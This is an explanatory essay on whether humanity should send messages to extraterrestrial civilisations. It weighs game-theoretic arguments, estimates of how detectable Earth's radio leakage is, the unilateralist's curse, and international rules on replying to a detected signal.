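The combined advice looks worse in a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold for cooperating is always above 0.5, because T − S is larger than R − P, so humans who assume p = 0.5 always confront. Extraterrestrials who assume p = 1 always cooperate. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, humans get 5 and the extraterrestrials get 0. The supposed sweet spot means persuading the other side that we will do as it does and then doing the opposite. If the extraterrestrials understood this strategy, they would set p to 0 and confront us.

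The simulation also can't show whether Earth should send anything. Every run begins with two civilisations already in a game, and neither can choose to stay undetected. Payoffs range from 0 to 100, which can't represent extinction if it is a thousand times as bad as a friendly reply is good. Fischer and Avrashi recognise that the risks may matter more than the gains and recommend cautious rules such as maximin, but a player who follows maximin in a prisoner's dilemma always confronts.

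### Whether a choice can be evidence

The main objection to the similarity rule is that it conflicts with dominance. Suppose the other side cooperates with fixed probability q. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 3q and confronting is worth 1 + 4q, so confronting is better by 1 + q whatever q is. The similarity rule avoids this result by letting q change with the player's own choice. At p = 0.8, a player puts the chance that the other side cooperates at 80% if it cooperates itself and at 20% if it confronts. But Earth's decision has no effect on one being made at the same time 50 light years away.

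A player's choice can be evidence of what the other player will do without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the extreme case, in which the other player is an exact replica who is bound to do whatever you do. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual confrontation, and the first is better. Evidential decision theorists accept this as a reason to cooperate, while causal decision theorists consider only what an act brings about and conclude that both replicas should confront. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades.

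*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies the evidential view to civilisations so far apart that they can never interact. It uses dependency equilibria. A dependency equilibrium is a shared set of beliefs about how everyone's choices are correlated, under which each player's choice is the best one given what it suggests about the others' choices. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if each side believes that the other will almost certainly match its choice, cooperating is worth about 3 and confronting about 1, so both cooperate. Mutual confrontation is also a dependency equilibrium, so the theory permits cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

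Even someone who accepts the evidential view should hesitate to apply it to METI. Treutlein's argument relies on a universe so large that it probably contains agents very like humans somewhere, but a message goes to particular stars, and whoever lives there may have little in common with us. In one of his examples, the gains from cooperation are roughly proportional to the square of each side's belief in the other, so halving that belief leaves about a quarter of the gain.

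### Saying as little as possible

Fischer and Avrashi advise senders to leave out human goals and intentions, even friendly ones. Senders should also leave out biology, history, culture and science, because any of these might reveal a difference. The message should instead be an assortment of plain, unrelated images that each express complete similarity. Using several images makes the listener less likely to read an unintended meaning into one of them.

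Almost every message so far breaks these rules. According to Nautilus' *We Better Think Twice About What We Say to ET*, the Arecibo message depicted DNA, the human form and the layout of the solar system. Zaitsev's Cosmic Calls carried an encyclopaedia.

Saying less doesn't make a transmission harder to detect. A listener can locate the source of a picture of two identical triangles as easily as the source of an encyclopaedia. A nearly empty message may therefore carry most of the danger of a full one while giving a friendly listener less to respond to. There is still a case for leaving out information that an enemy could use.

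Such images also might not raise the listener's p. They would show that the sender understands sameness, but they are as easy to fake as any other reassurance. A listener a million years ahead of us is unlikely to conclude from a few shapes that we reason as it does.

The rules also treat every difference as a danger, although cooperation depends more on similar reasoning than on similar aims. In Treutlein's model, players who all have the same values and circumstances have nothing to trade. Two civilisations might have more to offer each other if one is curious about biology and the other about mathematics. A message that hides every difference would also hide these opportunities to trade.

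### Choosing together or decades apart

The similarity rule applies when both sides choose without seeing what the other has done, as the students did with their sealed envelopes. A listener that receives Earth's message has already seen Earth's move. If the message counts as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, the listener gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by confronting. It can no longer infer anything about Earth's choice from its own, so even an evidential reasoner has reason to confront.

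The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with David Hume's two farmers, whose corn ripens on different days. The farmer whose corn ripens first won't return the favour once his own harvest is in, so the other doesn't help him, and both lose their crops. Solving Earth's game backwards in the same way gives 0 for cooperating and 1 for confronting. The result would change if the listener had bound itself in advance to reciprocate cooperation, but Earth couldn't verify such a commitment before sending.

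In a stag hunt, taking turns helps because a second hunter who sees the first go after the stag does best to join in, so the first can safely start. Whether delay helps or hurts a sender therefore depends on whether the listener would rather cooperate with humanity or exploit it, which humanity doesn't know.

A defender of the similarity model could say that the message is only a preliminary to a later choice, such as whether to launch a weapon. If Earth sends a message in 2030 and it arrives in 2080, the listener's decision that year and any decision on Earth before 2130 are simultaneous, so the model fits this stage better. But the listener would judge how alike the two sides are from the 2030 message, and the people deciding on Earth might be quite different by then. This is less of a problem for Kerins's rule, since a planet's size and its star's brightness hardly change in a century.

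In *This is What Game Theory Tells Us About Messaging Aliens*, Smith quotes Fischer's suggestion that, after exchanging identical shapes, the two sides "slowly raise the stakes", starting with small risks and moving to larger ones as trust grows. Wary strangers on Earth often do this, and they can take ten such steps in an afternoon. With a civilisation 50 light years away, ten exchanges would take a thousand years, and the listener would know Earth's location from the first message.

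## Whether Earth can still stay hidden

Premise 2 of the argument for silence is that a broadcast raises the chance of a hostile civilisation finding Earth. Many supporters of METI reject it because they think Earth has long been detectable. Douglas Vakoch, head of METI International, argues in *How Stephen Hawking Got It Wrong* (2024) that "it's too late to hide". He says that microbes have been changing the atmosphere for two billion years, that radio and television signals have been leaking into space for a century, and that any civilisation capable of interstellar travel would already know about us. Opponents reply that the leakage is faint, while a message is a powerful beam aimed at a star.

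### How much risk a message adds

Let λh be the average number of dangerous listeners, as in the earlier Poisson model. Let d0 be the chance that any one of them detects Earth without the message, and d1 the chance that it does so with the message. If every dangerous listener that finds Earth destroys it, Earth survives in silence with probability exp(−λh × d0) and survives after a message with probability exp(−λh × d1). The added risk is the difference:

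exp(−λh × d0) − exp(−λh × d1)

The table assumes that a dangerous listener is certain to notice the message, so d1 is 1.

| Chance of detection without a message (d0) | Added risk if λh = 0.01 | Added risk if λh = 1 | Added risk if λh = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 24% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.01% |

If there is one dangerous listener on average, the message adds a 63% risk when Earth is otherwise invisible, but only 4% when each such listener has a 90% chance of finding Earth anyway. If there are ten on average, the message adds little risk unless Earth is very well hidden, because at least one of them would probably find Earth even if it stayed silent.

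Supporters and opponents of METI can therefore agree on how many hostile civilisations exist and still disagree about the danger of a message. Vakoch's claim amounts to setting d0 at 1 for any civilisation able to reach us, which makes the added risk zero. John Billingham and James Benford's *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* calls for a moratorium and concludes that leakage has not revealed humanity to anyone, which puts d0 close to 0.

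### How far away Earth is detectable

Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, asked how far away a copy of humanity could detect Earth with instruments that humans have or are planning. Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025), in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, analysed twenty years of schedules for the NASA dishes that send commands to distant spacecraft. Both use the same formula for the range of a radio signal:

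range = √( E / (4π × S × N) × √(t / B) )

E is the transmission's strength, measured as the power a transmitter would need to look equally bright if it radiated in every direction. S is how far the signal has to stand out from the noise, N is the receiver's noise, t is the observing time and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the signal spreads. A signal has to be a hundred times stronger to carry ten times as far, and it carries further if its energy is concentrated at one frequency. Focusing the signal into a beam also greatly extends its range. The Arecibo radar used about a megawatt, but inside its beam it was as bright as a transmitter of 20 million megawatts radiating in all directions.

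*The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2012) assumed a larger receiver, with a collecting area of one square kilometre. The Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* (2025) reports preliminary results for radar. In the table, SKA means the dishes of the Square Kilometre Array, now under construction in South Africa. Despite the name, their collecting area will be only about a thirtieth of a square kilometre.

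| Sign of Earth | Range (light years) | Assumed receiver | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lights | 0.04 | planned 6-metre space telescope, 300 hours | Sheikh and colleagues |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 | SKA, 1 hour | Sheikh and colleagues |
| Nitrogen dioxide, mainly from burning fuel | 5.7 | planned 6-metre space telescope, 300 hours | Sheikh and colleagues |
| Typical radio link to spacecraft | 23 | 100-metre Green Bank dish, 30 minutes | Fan and colleagues |
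| Television station's carrier wave | 50 | one square kilometre | Haqq-Misra and colleagues |
| Radio link to spacecraft | 65 | SKA, 1 hour | Sheikh and colleagues |
| All airport radars combined | 200 | dish like Green Bank | Royal Astronomical Society |
| Planetary radar | 12,000 | SKA, 1 hour | Sheikh and colleagues |
| Military early-warning radar | 60,000 | one square kilometre | Haqq-Misra and colleagues |

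The two ranges for spacecraft links rest on very different assumptions. Sheikh and colleagues put the strength at 965 megawatts and assume a bandwidth of a hundredth of a hertz. Fan and colleagues' numbers for a typical link work out at about 420,000 megawatts, with an assumed bandwidth of a thousand hertz. The greater strength increases the range by a factor of about 21, and the wider bandwidth reduces it by a factor of about 18. These effects nearly cancel, so 65 light years is still a reasonable figure for a typical link and an SKA receiver.

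The range for airport radar is less certain. *How far are Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence after Kepler?* (2016) gives 30 light years for a single airport radar, even with the more sensitive SKA. The newer figure is for all the world's airports together, and by Universe Today's count it would put more than 120,000 stars within range. Sheikh and colleagues rate aviation and military radars as far weaker than that figure implies, between spacecraft links and mobile networks. Estimates for military radar also conflict. The range of 60,000 light years assumes a steady tone at one frequency, but Billingham and Benford say modern military radars hop between frequencies in a way that aliens could not detect.

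Television is the most famous source of Earth's radio leakage, but according to *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023), cable and the internet have ended its role as a major one. However, a listener 50 light years away would now be receiving signals from 1976, when television leakage was near its peak.

Most of the larger detection ranges describe how far away a signal will be detectable once it arrives. Even the earliest broadcasts have travelled only about 100 light years so far. This does little for the case against sending messages, because any star a new message reaches will already have received about a century of leaked signals.

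### Who would build the antenna

Billingham and Benford calculate that Parkes, a large radio telescope in Australia, could not detect Earth's television leakage even from the nearest star system. A listener 50 light years away would need an antenna area of about a square kilometre to detect it. Haqq-Misra and colleagues, who are much less worried about messaging, arrive at the same figure. The dispute is about whether anyone would build an antenna that large.

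Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, wrote in 2010 that aliens within a few hundred light years could find signs of us with an antenna the size of Chicago. Billingham and Benford priced this at $60 trillion, close to the annual output of the world economy. However, they used an area of 24,800 square kilometres, roughly that of the whole metropolitan region, while the city itself covers about 600. A listener wouldn't need even that much, because the required area grows with the square of the distance. By their figures, detecting a television carrier wave from 300 light years away would take 36 square kilometres and cost about $86 billion, less than humanity spent on the International Space Station.

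An older civilisation should find this easier still. Centauri Dreams' *SETI, METI, and Existential Risk* (2013) argues that a civilisation with robotic builders and a whole solar system's materials could build an antenna just to study Earth. Vakoch projects that if radio astronomy keeps improving at its past rate, humans will within 200 years be able to detect leakage like ours from 500 light years away. A civilisation that can send a weapon between stars has probably passed that point, so d0 is likely to be higher for dangerous listeners than for listeners in general.

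A civilisation able to detect Earth still has to look for it. A very sensitive antenna covers only a small patch of sky, so its owners would have to point it at the Sun. If they gave an hour to each of the 120,000 stars within 200 light years, a full survey would take 14 years. A patient civilisation could do that, but some may not be interested.

A civilisation that never examines the Sun would miss both a message and the leakage, so d1 can be far below 1. Suppose λh is 1 and only a fifth of dangerous civilisations ever examine the Sun. Even if all of these would notice a message and none would notice the leakage, the added risk is 18%, compared with 63% if every dangerous civilisation were looking. If half of the fifth that look would find the leakage anyway, the added risk falls from 18% to 9%.

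Centauri Dreams' *Whispering At The Stars* (2017), about a message Vakoch sent that year to a star 12 light years away, gives another reason to doubt that anyone nearby can detect Earth's leakage. It argues that if the star's inhabitants were advanced enough to do so, their own leakage would be greater and we would have detected it. This would follow if leakage grew with technology, but Earth's television leakage has shrunk as technology has improved. An advanced civilisation might have excellent receivers and send almost everything by cable and laser.

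David Brin raised a different objection, telling Gizmodo that Haqq-Misra and colleagues had ignored colonisation: "If travel happens, then the number of sites skyrockets." Their paper mentions the possibility in a footnote but sets it aside. More sites would mean more listeners and so a larger λh, but some would also be closer to Earth, where the leakage is stronger, so colonisation would raise d0 too.

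### Where the beams point

Planetary radar has by far the greatest range of the emissions that Sheikh and colleagues studied, but astronomers point it at asteroids and planets, so it reaches a star only by chance. Billingham and Benford estimate that an Arecibo beam covered one part in 100,000 of the sky. With about 2,000 roughly Sun-like stars within 100 light years, a beam had a 2% chance of including one. The radar spent only about an hour a year in its most detectable mode, which brings the combined probability down to about one in 500,000. They call this negligible.

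That is the chance at a random moment, so it suits a listener that looks at the Sun once but is misleading for one that watches continuously. Billingham and Benford say that each spell in this mode lasted about a minute, so there were about 60 a year. If the radar pointed in a new direction each time, its beam would have reached an average of 1.2 of those 2,000 stars a year. Any particular star would have had a 0.06% chance per year, or about 3% over fifty years.

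Spacecraft links are weaker but more regular. Fan and colleagues found that the beams of the Deep Space Network covered about 15% of the sky between 2005 and 2024. The network pointed within five degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit, where most spacecraft travel, for 79% of its transmission time. A dish like Green Bank could detect a typical link from up to 23 light years away, and 128 known systems lie within that distance. If these are evenly spread over the sky, the beams have crossed about 19 of them.

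A listener could also work out when to look. From a point where Earth and Mars line up, it would have had a 77% chance of observing during a transmission, because NASA talks to its Mars missions for most of the year. That is about 400,000 times the chance for an observer in a random place at a random time. Even in the zone from which Earth can be seen crossing the Sun, an average spot receives only about 13 minutes of transmission a year. So d0 varies greatly from star to star, and we can't settle the argument about how visible Earth is with a single number.

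Messages are much rarer than radar transmissions. *Detection Probability of Terrestrial Radio Signals by a Hostile Super-civilization* (Zaitsev, 2008) compared them with about 1,400 sets of radar observations and concluded that aliens were a million times less likely to detect the messages. This may be roughly right across the whole sky. But aliens at a star chosen as a target are more likely to detect the message than the radar, because the star is certain to be in the message's beam and had only a few per cent chance of ever being in Arecibo's radar beam.

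The first Cosmic Call was sent to targets 52 to 70 light years away. Billingham and Benford calculated how far away a listener could read its slowest version, and how far away one could only detect its energy by adding up four hours of signal.

| Receiver | Can read the message | Can notice the energy |
|---|---|---|
| 70-metre dish like the one that sent it | 3 light years | 108 light years |
| SKA | 19 light years | 648 light years |

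With either receiver, listeners at the target stars could detect something unusual coming from the Sun's direction but couldn't read the message. Detection is all a hostile listener needs. These figures are hard to reconcile with Billingham and Benford's view that such messages would almost certainly go unnoticed, unless nobody is looking. Cosmic Call may have revealed Earth's location without giving friendly listeners a message they could answer.

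### Life, technology and an invitation

A civilisation could find life on Earth without finding technology, or find both without receiving an invitation. Sending a message affects each of these differently, but people who claim that Earth is already visible often treat them as the same thing.

Life is the oldest detectable sign of Earth, since oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago. A message sent today can't change how visible that sign is. Vidal and colleagues note that observers around stars from which Earth can be seen crossing the Sun could have detected its biosphere billions of years ago. Within about twenty years, humans expect to have space telescopes that can detect biospheres on nearby planets, and dangerous civilisations have probably had such telescopes for a long time. For detecting life, d0 may well be close to 1.

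Technology is harder to find. Nitrogen dioxide from engines and power stations would be detectable from only 5.7 light years away, even at its 1980 concentration, which was two to three times today's. It also has natural sources, so an observer might not recognise it as pollution. Radio signals are clearer evidence. In the National Space Society's *METI International Special*, the geoscientist James Kasting suggests that curious observers would find oxygen, build a bigger telescope to look for methane, and then point a large radio telescope at a planet they already knew had life. He concludes that any intelligent aliens within about 50 light years probably know about us. This sequence is plausible for a civilisation that finds few living planets, but one that has found a million might not get round to studying ours.

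A civilisation that receives an invitation also learns that somebody here wants to talk. This matters little if the civilisation is hostile, because, as Haqq-Misra and colleagues point out, it can learn that humans exist without understanding the signal. But it could be decisive for the friendly civilisations mentioned earlier that wait for a deliberate message.

Supporters of METI need something like this, because if everyone already knows about Earth and a message changes nothing, there is no reason to send one. Suppose there is one friendly and one dangerous listener on average, and each has a 90% chance of finding Earth without a message and is certain to find it with one. If friendly listeners answer anyone they detect, the message adds about 4 percentage points to both the chance of a reply and the chance of destruction, so Earth should send it only if destruction is less bad than a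 reply is good. If they answer only invitations, the message adds 63 points to the chance of a reply and still only 4 to the risk, so Earth should send it if destruction is less than 16 times as bad as a reply is good.

Sixteen is still far below the thousand used in earlier examples. Being already visible strengthens the case for messaging, but supporters would also have to show that friendly civilisations greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

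### Two billion years without an attack

Vakoch adds that any paranoid aliens have had "plenty of time to come to Earth". If hunters destroyed every living planet they found, they should have destroyed Earth long ago. Suppose such attacks happen at random and at a constant rate. If the rate were 1.5 per billion years, Earth would have had only a 5% chance of going two billion years without an attack. Even at that rate, the risk over the next thousand years would be less than one in 600,000.

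The selection effect that weakened Jebari and Asker's argument also weakens this one, but this argument is stronger as a point about motive. A civilisation that wanted to remove all other life or take over habitable planets had no reason to wait for humans to invent radio.

However, hunters may respond only to technology. Liu's hunters kill out of fear, and bacteria are no threat. Destroying every planet with microbes could also be a huge and pointless job if life is common. Earth has emitted radio signals for only about a century, which is too short for an attack from most nearby stars to have arrived. A signal that left Earth in 1930 would reach a star 32 light years away in 1962, and a projectile sent back at half the speed of light would arrive in 2026. Only about 500 of the 120,000 stars within 200 light years are that close. Humanity's survival so far is therefore almost no evidence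 about whether hunters of technology exist.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a hunter that feared new technology would keep watch on living planets, since technology might appear there. If it noticed Earth's oxygen a billion years ago, it could have pointed a radio telescope at Earth or left a probe in the solar system, and it would then have detected humanity's first strong transmitters without any message. So the more careful the hunter, the higher d0 is. A message mainly exposes Earth to hunters that can strike but don't monitor living planets closely. Such hunters might exist, but it would be odd for them to fear new technology and not watch closely for it.

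### The price of going quiet

If Earth had to avoid exposure no matter what, banning messages would not be enough. Haqq-Misra and colleagues ask whether humanity should stop using radio altogether. Their working assumption is that it should not, because radio's benefits, such as military communication and asteroid tracking, far outweigh the expected harm from being noticed. They can't prove this, since nobody can estimate the harm. They also think that messages less detectable than the existing leakage may continue, because these add nothing to the risk. That is true for the sky as a whole but not always for the target star, judging by the Cosmic Call figures.

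*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (Haqq-Misra, 2018) notes that an extreme moratorium would also cover city lights and industrial gases. Shostak has argued that concealing Earth's leakage would be far too burdensome. Even if humanity concealed all of it, the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere could still be detected as a possible sign of life.

But a planet can be more or less visible, and some reductions would take little effort. Television leakage is shrinking even though no one is trying to reduce it. Spacecraft links could move from radio to lasers, which space agencies are already testing because they carry more data. Fan and colleagues describe a laser beam 0.2 arcseconds wide, nearly 700 times narrower than the Deep Space Network's narrowest beam. Fewer stars would fall within it, and if it were aimed at a spacecraft orbiting another planet, that planet would often block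 the light that missed the spacecraft.

Asteroid radar is harder to replace because it measures orbits precisely, and astronomers need it to recognise some objects that might hit Earth. According to Haqq-Misra and colleagues, surveys have found little risk of a civilisation-ending impact in the next several hundred years, so the main benefit now is protection against regional disasters. Operators could keep most of that benefit and reduce Earth's exposure by waiting for an asteroid to move on when a Sun-like star within 100 light years lies behind it, which may be true of only 2% of pointings.

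New technology could easily cancel such reductions. Billingham and Benford expect future microwave beams for powering spacecraft to reach a strength of about 10^17 watts, 5,000 times that of Arecibo's radar. An opponent of METI who ignored such a project would be hard to take seriously. But it is consistent to accept radar and reject messages, because radar brings benefits even if nobody is out there, while a message, apart from its value as education or art, is useful mainly if someone answers.

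It is not entirely too late to hide. Nobody can recall the signals that have already left, but if all leakage stopped in 2030, the signals would form a shell about 100 light years thick that passed each star once. A civilisation that checked the Sun every ten years would have about ten chances to notice the shell. One that checked every thousand years would have a 10% chance of looking while it was passing, and if it missed the shell, its later checks would find a living planet with no sign of radio.

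## One sender can end the silence for everyone

The calculations so far treat Earth as a single player that either broadcasts or stays silent. But anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can end the silence for the whole planet, because a listener that locates the sender has also located everyone else. Shuch (2015), in *Who Speaks for Earth?*, writes that the equipment is now within reach of many institutions, businesses and individuals. Even if the argument for silence is correct, Earth will stay silent only if all of them accept it.

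### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 careful, well-meaning groups could each send a powerful message that would in fact be dangerous, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and sending it. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance that at least one transmits is 64%. With 100 groups, it is over 99%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have released rabbits, and it took only one who thought a few "could do little harm".

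In their model, each of N groups estimates the value of an action. The estimate is the true value V plus a random error, and a group acts if its estimate is positive. If F(x) is the chance that the error is below x, the chance that somebody takes a harmful action is

1 − F(−V)^N

When V is below zero by one standard deviation of the error, a single group has a 16% chance of acting, and the chance that at least one of four groups acts is about 50%.

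The 64% figure holds only if the groups' errors are independent. If all 20 groups rely on the same mistaken study, they are right or wrong together and the chance falls to 5%. But if each group made a fresh judgement every decade, with the same error rate, the chance of a transmission within fifty years would be over 99%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which groups that could act alone make themselves less likely to do so, enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to follow it. The groups can pool their evidence and arguments. If they still disagree, each can correct its estimate, as a sensible bidder does knowing that the winner of an auction is usually whoever overvalued the goods most. A group that alone wants to transmit should ask how likely it is to be the one that is wrong. Finally, a group can keep its opinion but leave the decision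 to a law, an institution or a majority vote.

The second method needs no communication. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, and each of the 20 groups sends only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Each group's chance of wrongly sending then drops from 5% to 0.4%, and the chance that at least one group does so drops from 64% to about 8%.

### If silence is the mistake

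If every group has to agree before anyone transmits, a single group that wrongly fears a worthwhile message can block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and their examples include vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. The table shows results for 20 groups, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, whether the message is dangerous or worthwhile.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous message goes out | Chance that a worthwhile message stays unsent |
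|---|---|---|
| Any group may send | 64% | almost 0 |
| A majority must agree | less than one in 10 million | less than one in 10 million |
| Every group must agree | almost 0 | 64% |

Majority voting looks far better than either alternative, but the tiny probabilities again depend on voters making independent errors. A vote corrects for having many possible senders, but it can't correct an error that most voters share, and everyone judging METI has the same lack of evidence about other civilisations. If destruction is a thousand times as bad as a friendly reply is good, that may also justify requiring more than a bare majority. A group can reconsider a message it wrongly withheld, although a civilisation that needed help might not have time to do so.

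It also matters who votes. Bostrom and colleagues suggest polling the groups able to act, since these are usually easy to identify. But they note that this favours the enthusiasts, because it leaves out groups that have no transmitter because they decided long ago that transmitting was a bad idea. They also consider giving a vote to everyone the action would affect, which for METI means all of humanity.

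Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom a majority would have stopped, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse did some good by offsetting it. Neither reply settles how much deference is right for METI, but most mavericks' mistakes were easier to survive than an attack would be.

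The curse has already affected METI. According to The SETI League, the SETI Institute in California rejected a proposal by Vakoch and Shostak to immediately begin high-power transmissions to nearby stars. Vakoch then founded METI International with the same aim and transmitted in 2017. NASA Watch quotes the Berkeley SETI researcher Dan Werthimer as saying that 98% of astronomers and SETI researchers consider METI potentially dangerous. Even if that figure is right, someone in the other 2% could still transmit.

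### Who may speak for Earth

In February 2015, just before a debate on METI at a scientific conference in San Jose, dozens of scientists and others, including Brin and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, signed a statement against transmitting without consultation. Their main demand was a "worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" before anyone sends a message (*Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?*, The Space Review). They also wanted the decision itself to rest on "a worldwide consensus" (Associations Now, 2015).

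A discussion could take a year and leave people free to disagree, but requiring consensus gives everyone a veto. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a worthwhile message, the chance that at least one would block it would be over 99.99%.

One signatory based the case on consent, writing in HuffPost that "Nobody elected us." The signatory argued that scientists could debate every other point, but that access to a telescope gives nobody the right to speak for the planet, and that the UN General Assembly should set the rules. Gertz (2017), in *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI*, recommends regulation by agencies, national laws and international treaties.

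Supporters of METI answer that such a process could never finish. Shostak told reporters in San Jose that he didn't know what the "decision metric" would be for permission to transmit or for the content of a message. They also defend METI as research. In National Geographic's *If it's too late for Earth to hide*, Vakoch calls it a complement to listening, and scientists don't normally ask the world's permission to start an observing programme.

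The appeal to freedom of research is the weaker of these answers. That freedom protects what scientists study and publish, but researchers running a medical trial still need the consent of the people it might harm. Supporters of messaging therefore also have to argue that the risk is negligible, which is the point in dispute. They might argue that radio leakage has already exposed Earth.

Supporters of messaging have a better reply on representation. Nobody elected the people who want Earth to stay silent either, and if contact would bring great benefits, everyone would lose them if Earth stayed silent. The General Assembly also doesn't represent the people the decision would affect most, since a reply from 50 light years away would reach people who are not yet born. The former American diplomat Michael Michaud lists "who speaks for the Earth" and "who decides" as separate questions. A public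 body could decide whether the risk is acceptable without writing a message that represents eight billion people.

Brin compares the pause he wants with one in genetic engineering. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA, and at the Asilomar conference in February 1975 they settled on guidelines for resuming them. The episode shows that scientists can restrain themselves without a law. But the biologists could study their microbes in a laboratory, whereas nobody can run a small, contained test of how another civilisation would react.

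### Whether anyone could know the answer

In his 2018 paper on Earth's detectability, Haqq-Misra argues that waiting for more information is pointless because the question is undecidable. He writes the value of a message as

U = p × M − C

where p is the chance that somebody detects it, M the average value of the response and C the cost of sending. The "METI risk problem" is whether M is positive or negative. He offers a proof that no procedure can answer this before another civilisation has been found.

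The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a perfect checker existed. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it won't. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker is impossible.

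Haqq-Misra imagines a machine that takes all available observations and either outputs a verdict that contact would be beneficial or harmful, or outputs none. He then adds a second machine that stops only if the first outputs a verdict. Predicting whether the first machine will output a verdict requires knowing whether the second will stop. This is a form of the halting problem, which is undecidable, so he concludes that the METI risk problem is undecidable too.

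This reduction runs in the wrong direction. To prove a problem undecidable, one must show that a method for solving it would also solve the halting problem. Haqq-Misra shows instead that a method for solving the halting problem would reveal whether his first machine reaches a verdict. Even easy problems can be turned into halting questions this way. A program could test whether 7 is prime and stop once it had an answer, but 7 is still provably prime. His contradiction also never arises, because if the first machine always gives a verdict, the second always stops.

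Even if the proof were valid, his conclusion would not follow. Undecidability means that no single method works for every case, but many individual cases are still easy. For example, a program that counts to ten and stops will clearly halt. Likewise, we could have evidence about a particular civilisation without a general method for judging all of them. A sender also doesn't need certainty, since evidence that changes the estimated ratio of friendly to hostile listeners can change the decision.

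His informal point is more persuasive. Astronomers can't currently observe anyone's motives, so a moratorium that lasts until the risk is known could last until SETI succeeds. But he assumes that only a detection would resolve the question, and even that might not, because a hostile civilisation could send a friendly message. His proof would also still apply after a detection, since the first machine may take any information as its input.

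He then sets out three policies, each of which replaces the missing answer with an assumption.

| Policy | Assumed value of contact | What happens to messaging | Earth's future detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary malevolence | negative | none until SETI succeeds | lower than today |
| Assumed benevolence | positive | begins when the expected benefit exceeds the cost | higher than today |
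| Preliminary neutrality | zero | continues as funds allow until SETI or METI succeeds, then stops for global discussion | about the same |

Some supporters of the first policy would wait even longer, until humanity has matured morally. Haqq-Misra asks why they would search at all if they don't plan to reply for centuries. One answer is that a discovery would be valuable even if nobody replied. The second policy also allows waiting, because better telescopes will identify better targets and make messaging cheaper.

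He proposes the third policy himself. If M is zero, a message is worth −C, so governments have no reason to pay for one, but private senders may spend their own money. However, M is an average, and setting it to zero is a strong assumption. If destruction is a thousand times as bad as a friendly reply is good, the average is zero only when friendly replies are exactly a thousand times as likely as destruction. The policy also leaves the decision to whichever private sender is most optimistic, which is how the unilateralist's curse arises.

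### The rules as they stand

Scientists have written principles for contact, but these mostly concern what to do after a discovery. The International Academy of Astronautics adopted the first version in 1989 and a shorter one in 2010. In *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), Garrett, Denning and colleagues describe the latest revision, which began in 2022. They invited more than 350 people to comment on a draft and received 30 responses. The clause on replying was among the most contested. A 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 version, and one in August 2025 offered milder wording as an alternative.

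The stricter approach prevailed. Under Principle 7 of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, dated 1 June 2026, SETI practitioners should cooperate with international consultations on whether to answer a confirmed detection and what to say. The consultations should take place through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. "Pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent." The Academy leaves the procedure to a separate agreement.

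The declaration covers only replies. A footnote excludes the "separate and distinct subject" of messaging before anyone has confirmed a signal, so the declaration doesn't cover anything METI groups have sent so far. The declaration also doesn't bind anyone to withhold a reply. The Academy is a non-governmental organisation, and Garrett and colleagues decided against asking institutions to sign. Wright and colleagues reported in 2022 that METI faced no significant restrictions apart from a lack of government funding.

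It is odd to require consultation before replying to a civilisation but not before sending an unprompted message. Less is at stake in an unprompted message because it probably has no recipient, while a reply certainly has one. But, as with exposure, a smaller chance of being heard reduces the expected benefit and harm by the same proportion, so the balance between them doesn't change. If all of humanity should have a say in judging that balance before a reply, it's hard to see why one sender should judge it alone before an unprompted message.

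The omission doesn't mean that the Academy's SETI committee approves of METI. Its chair, Michael Garrett, said in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* (Cooper, 2026) that he was "pretty sure" the committee would advise against replying and would not consider METI very useful.

### When listening divides states

Most opponents of METI regard listening as safe. The geophysicist Ken Wisian, a retired US Air Force general, and the anthropologist John Traphagan disagreed in a 2020 paper because they feared what governments would do after a discovery. Wisian (2020) summarises the argument in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*. A signal might contain knowledge that would let one country dominate the rest. Perhaps only a dozen large facilities could receive the signal and answer it. A great power might therefore try to keep its own access and destroy everyone else's,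 which could cause a world war over information.

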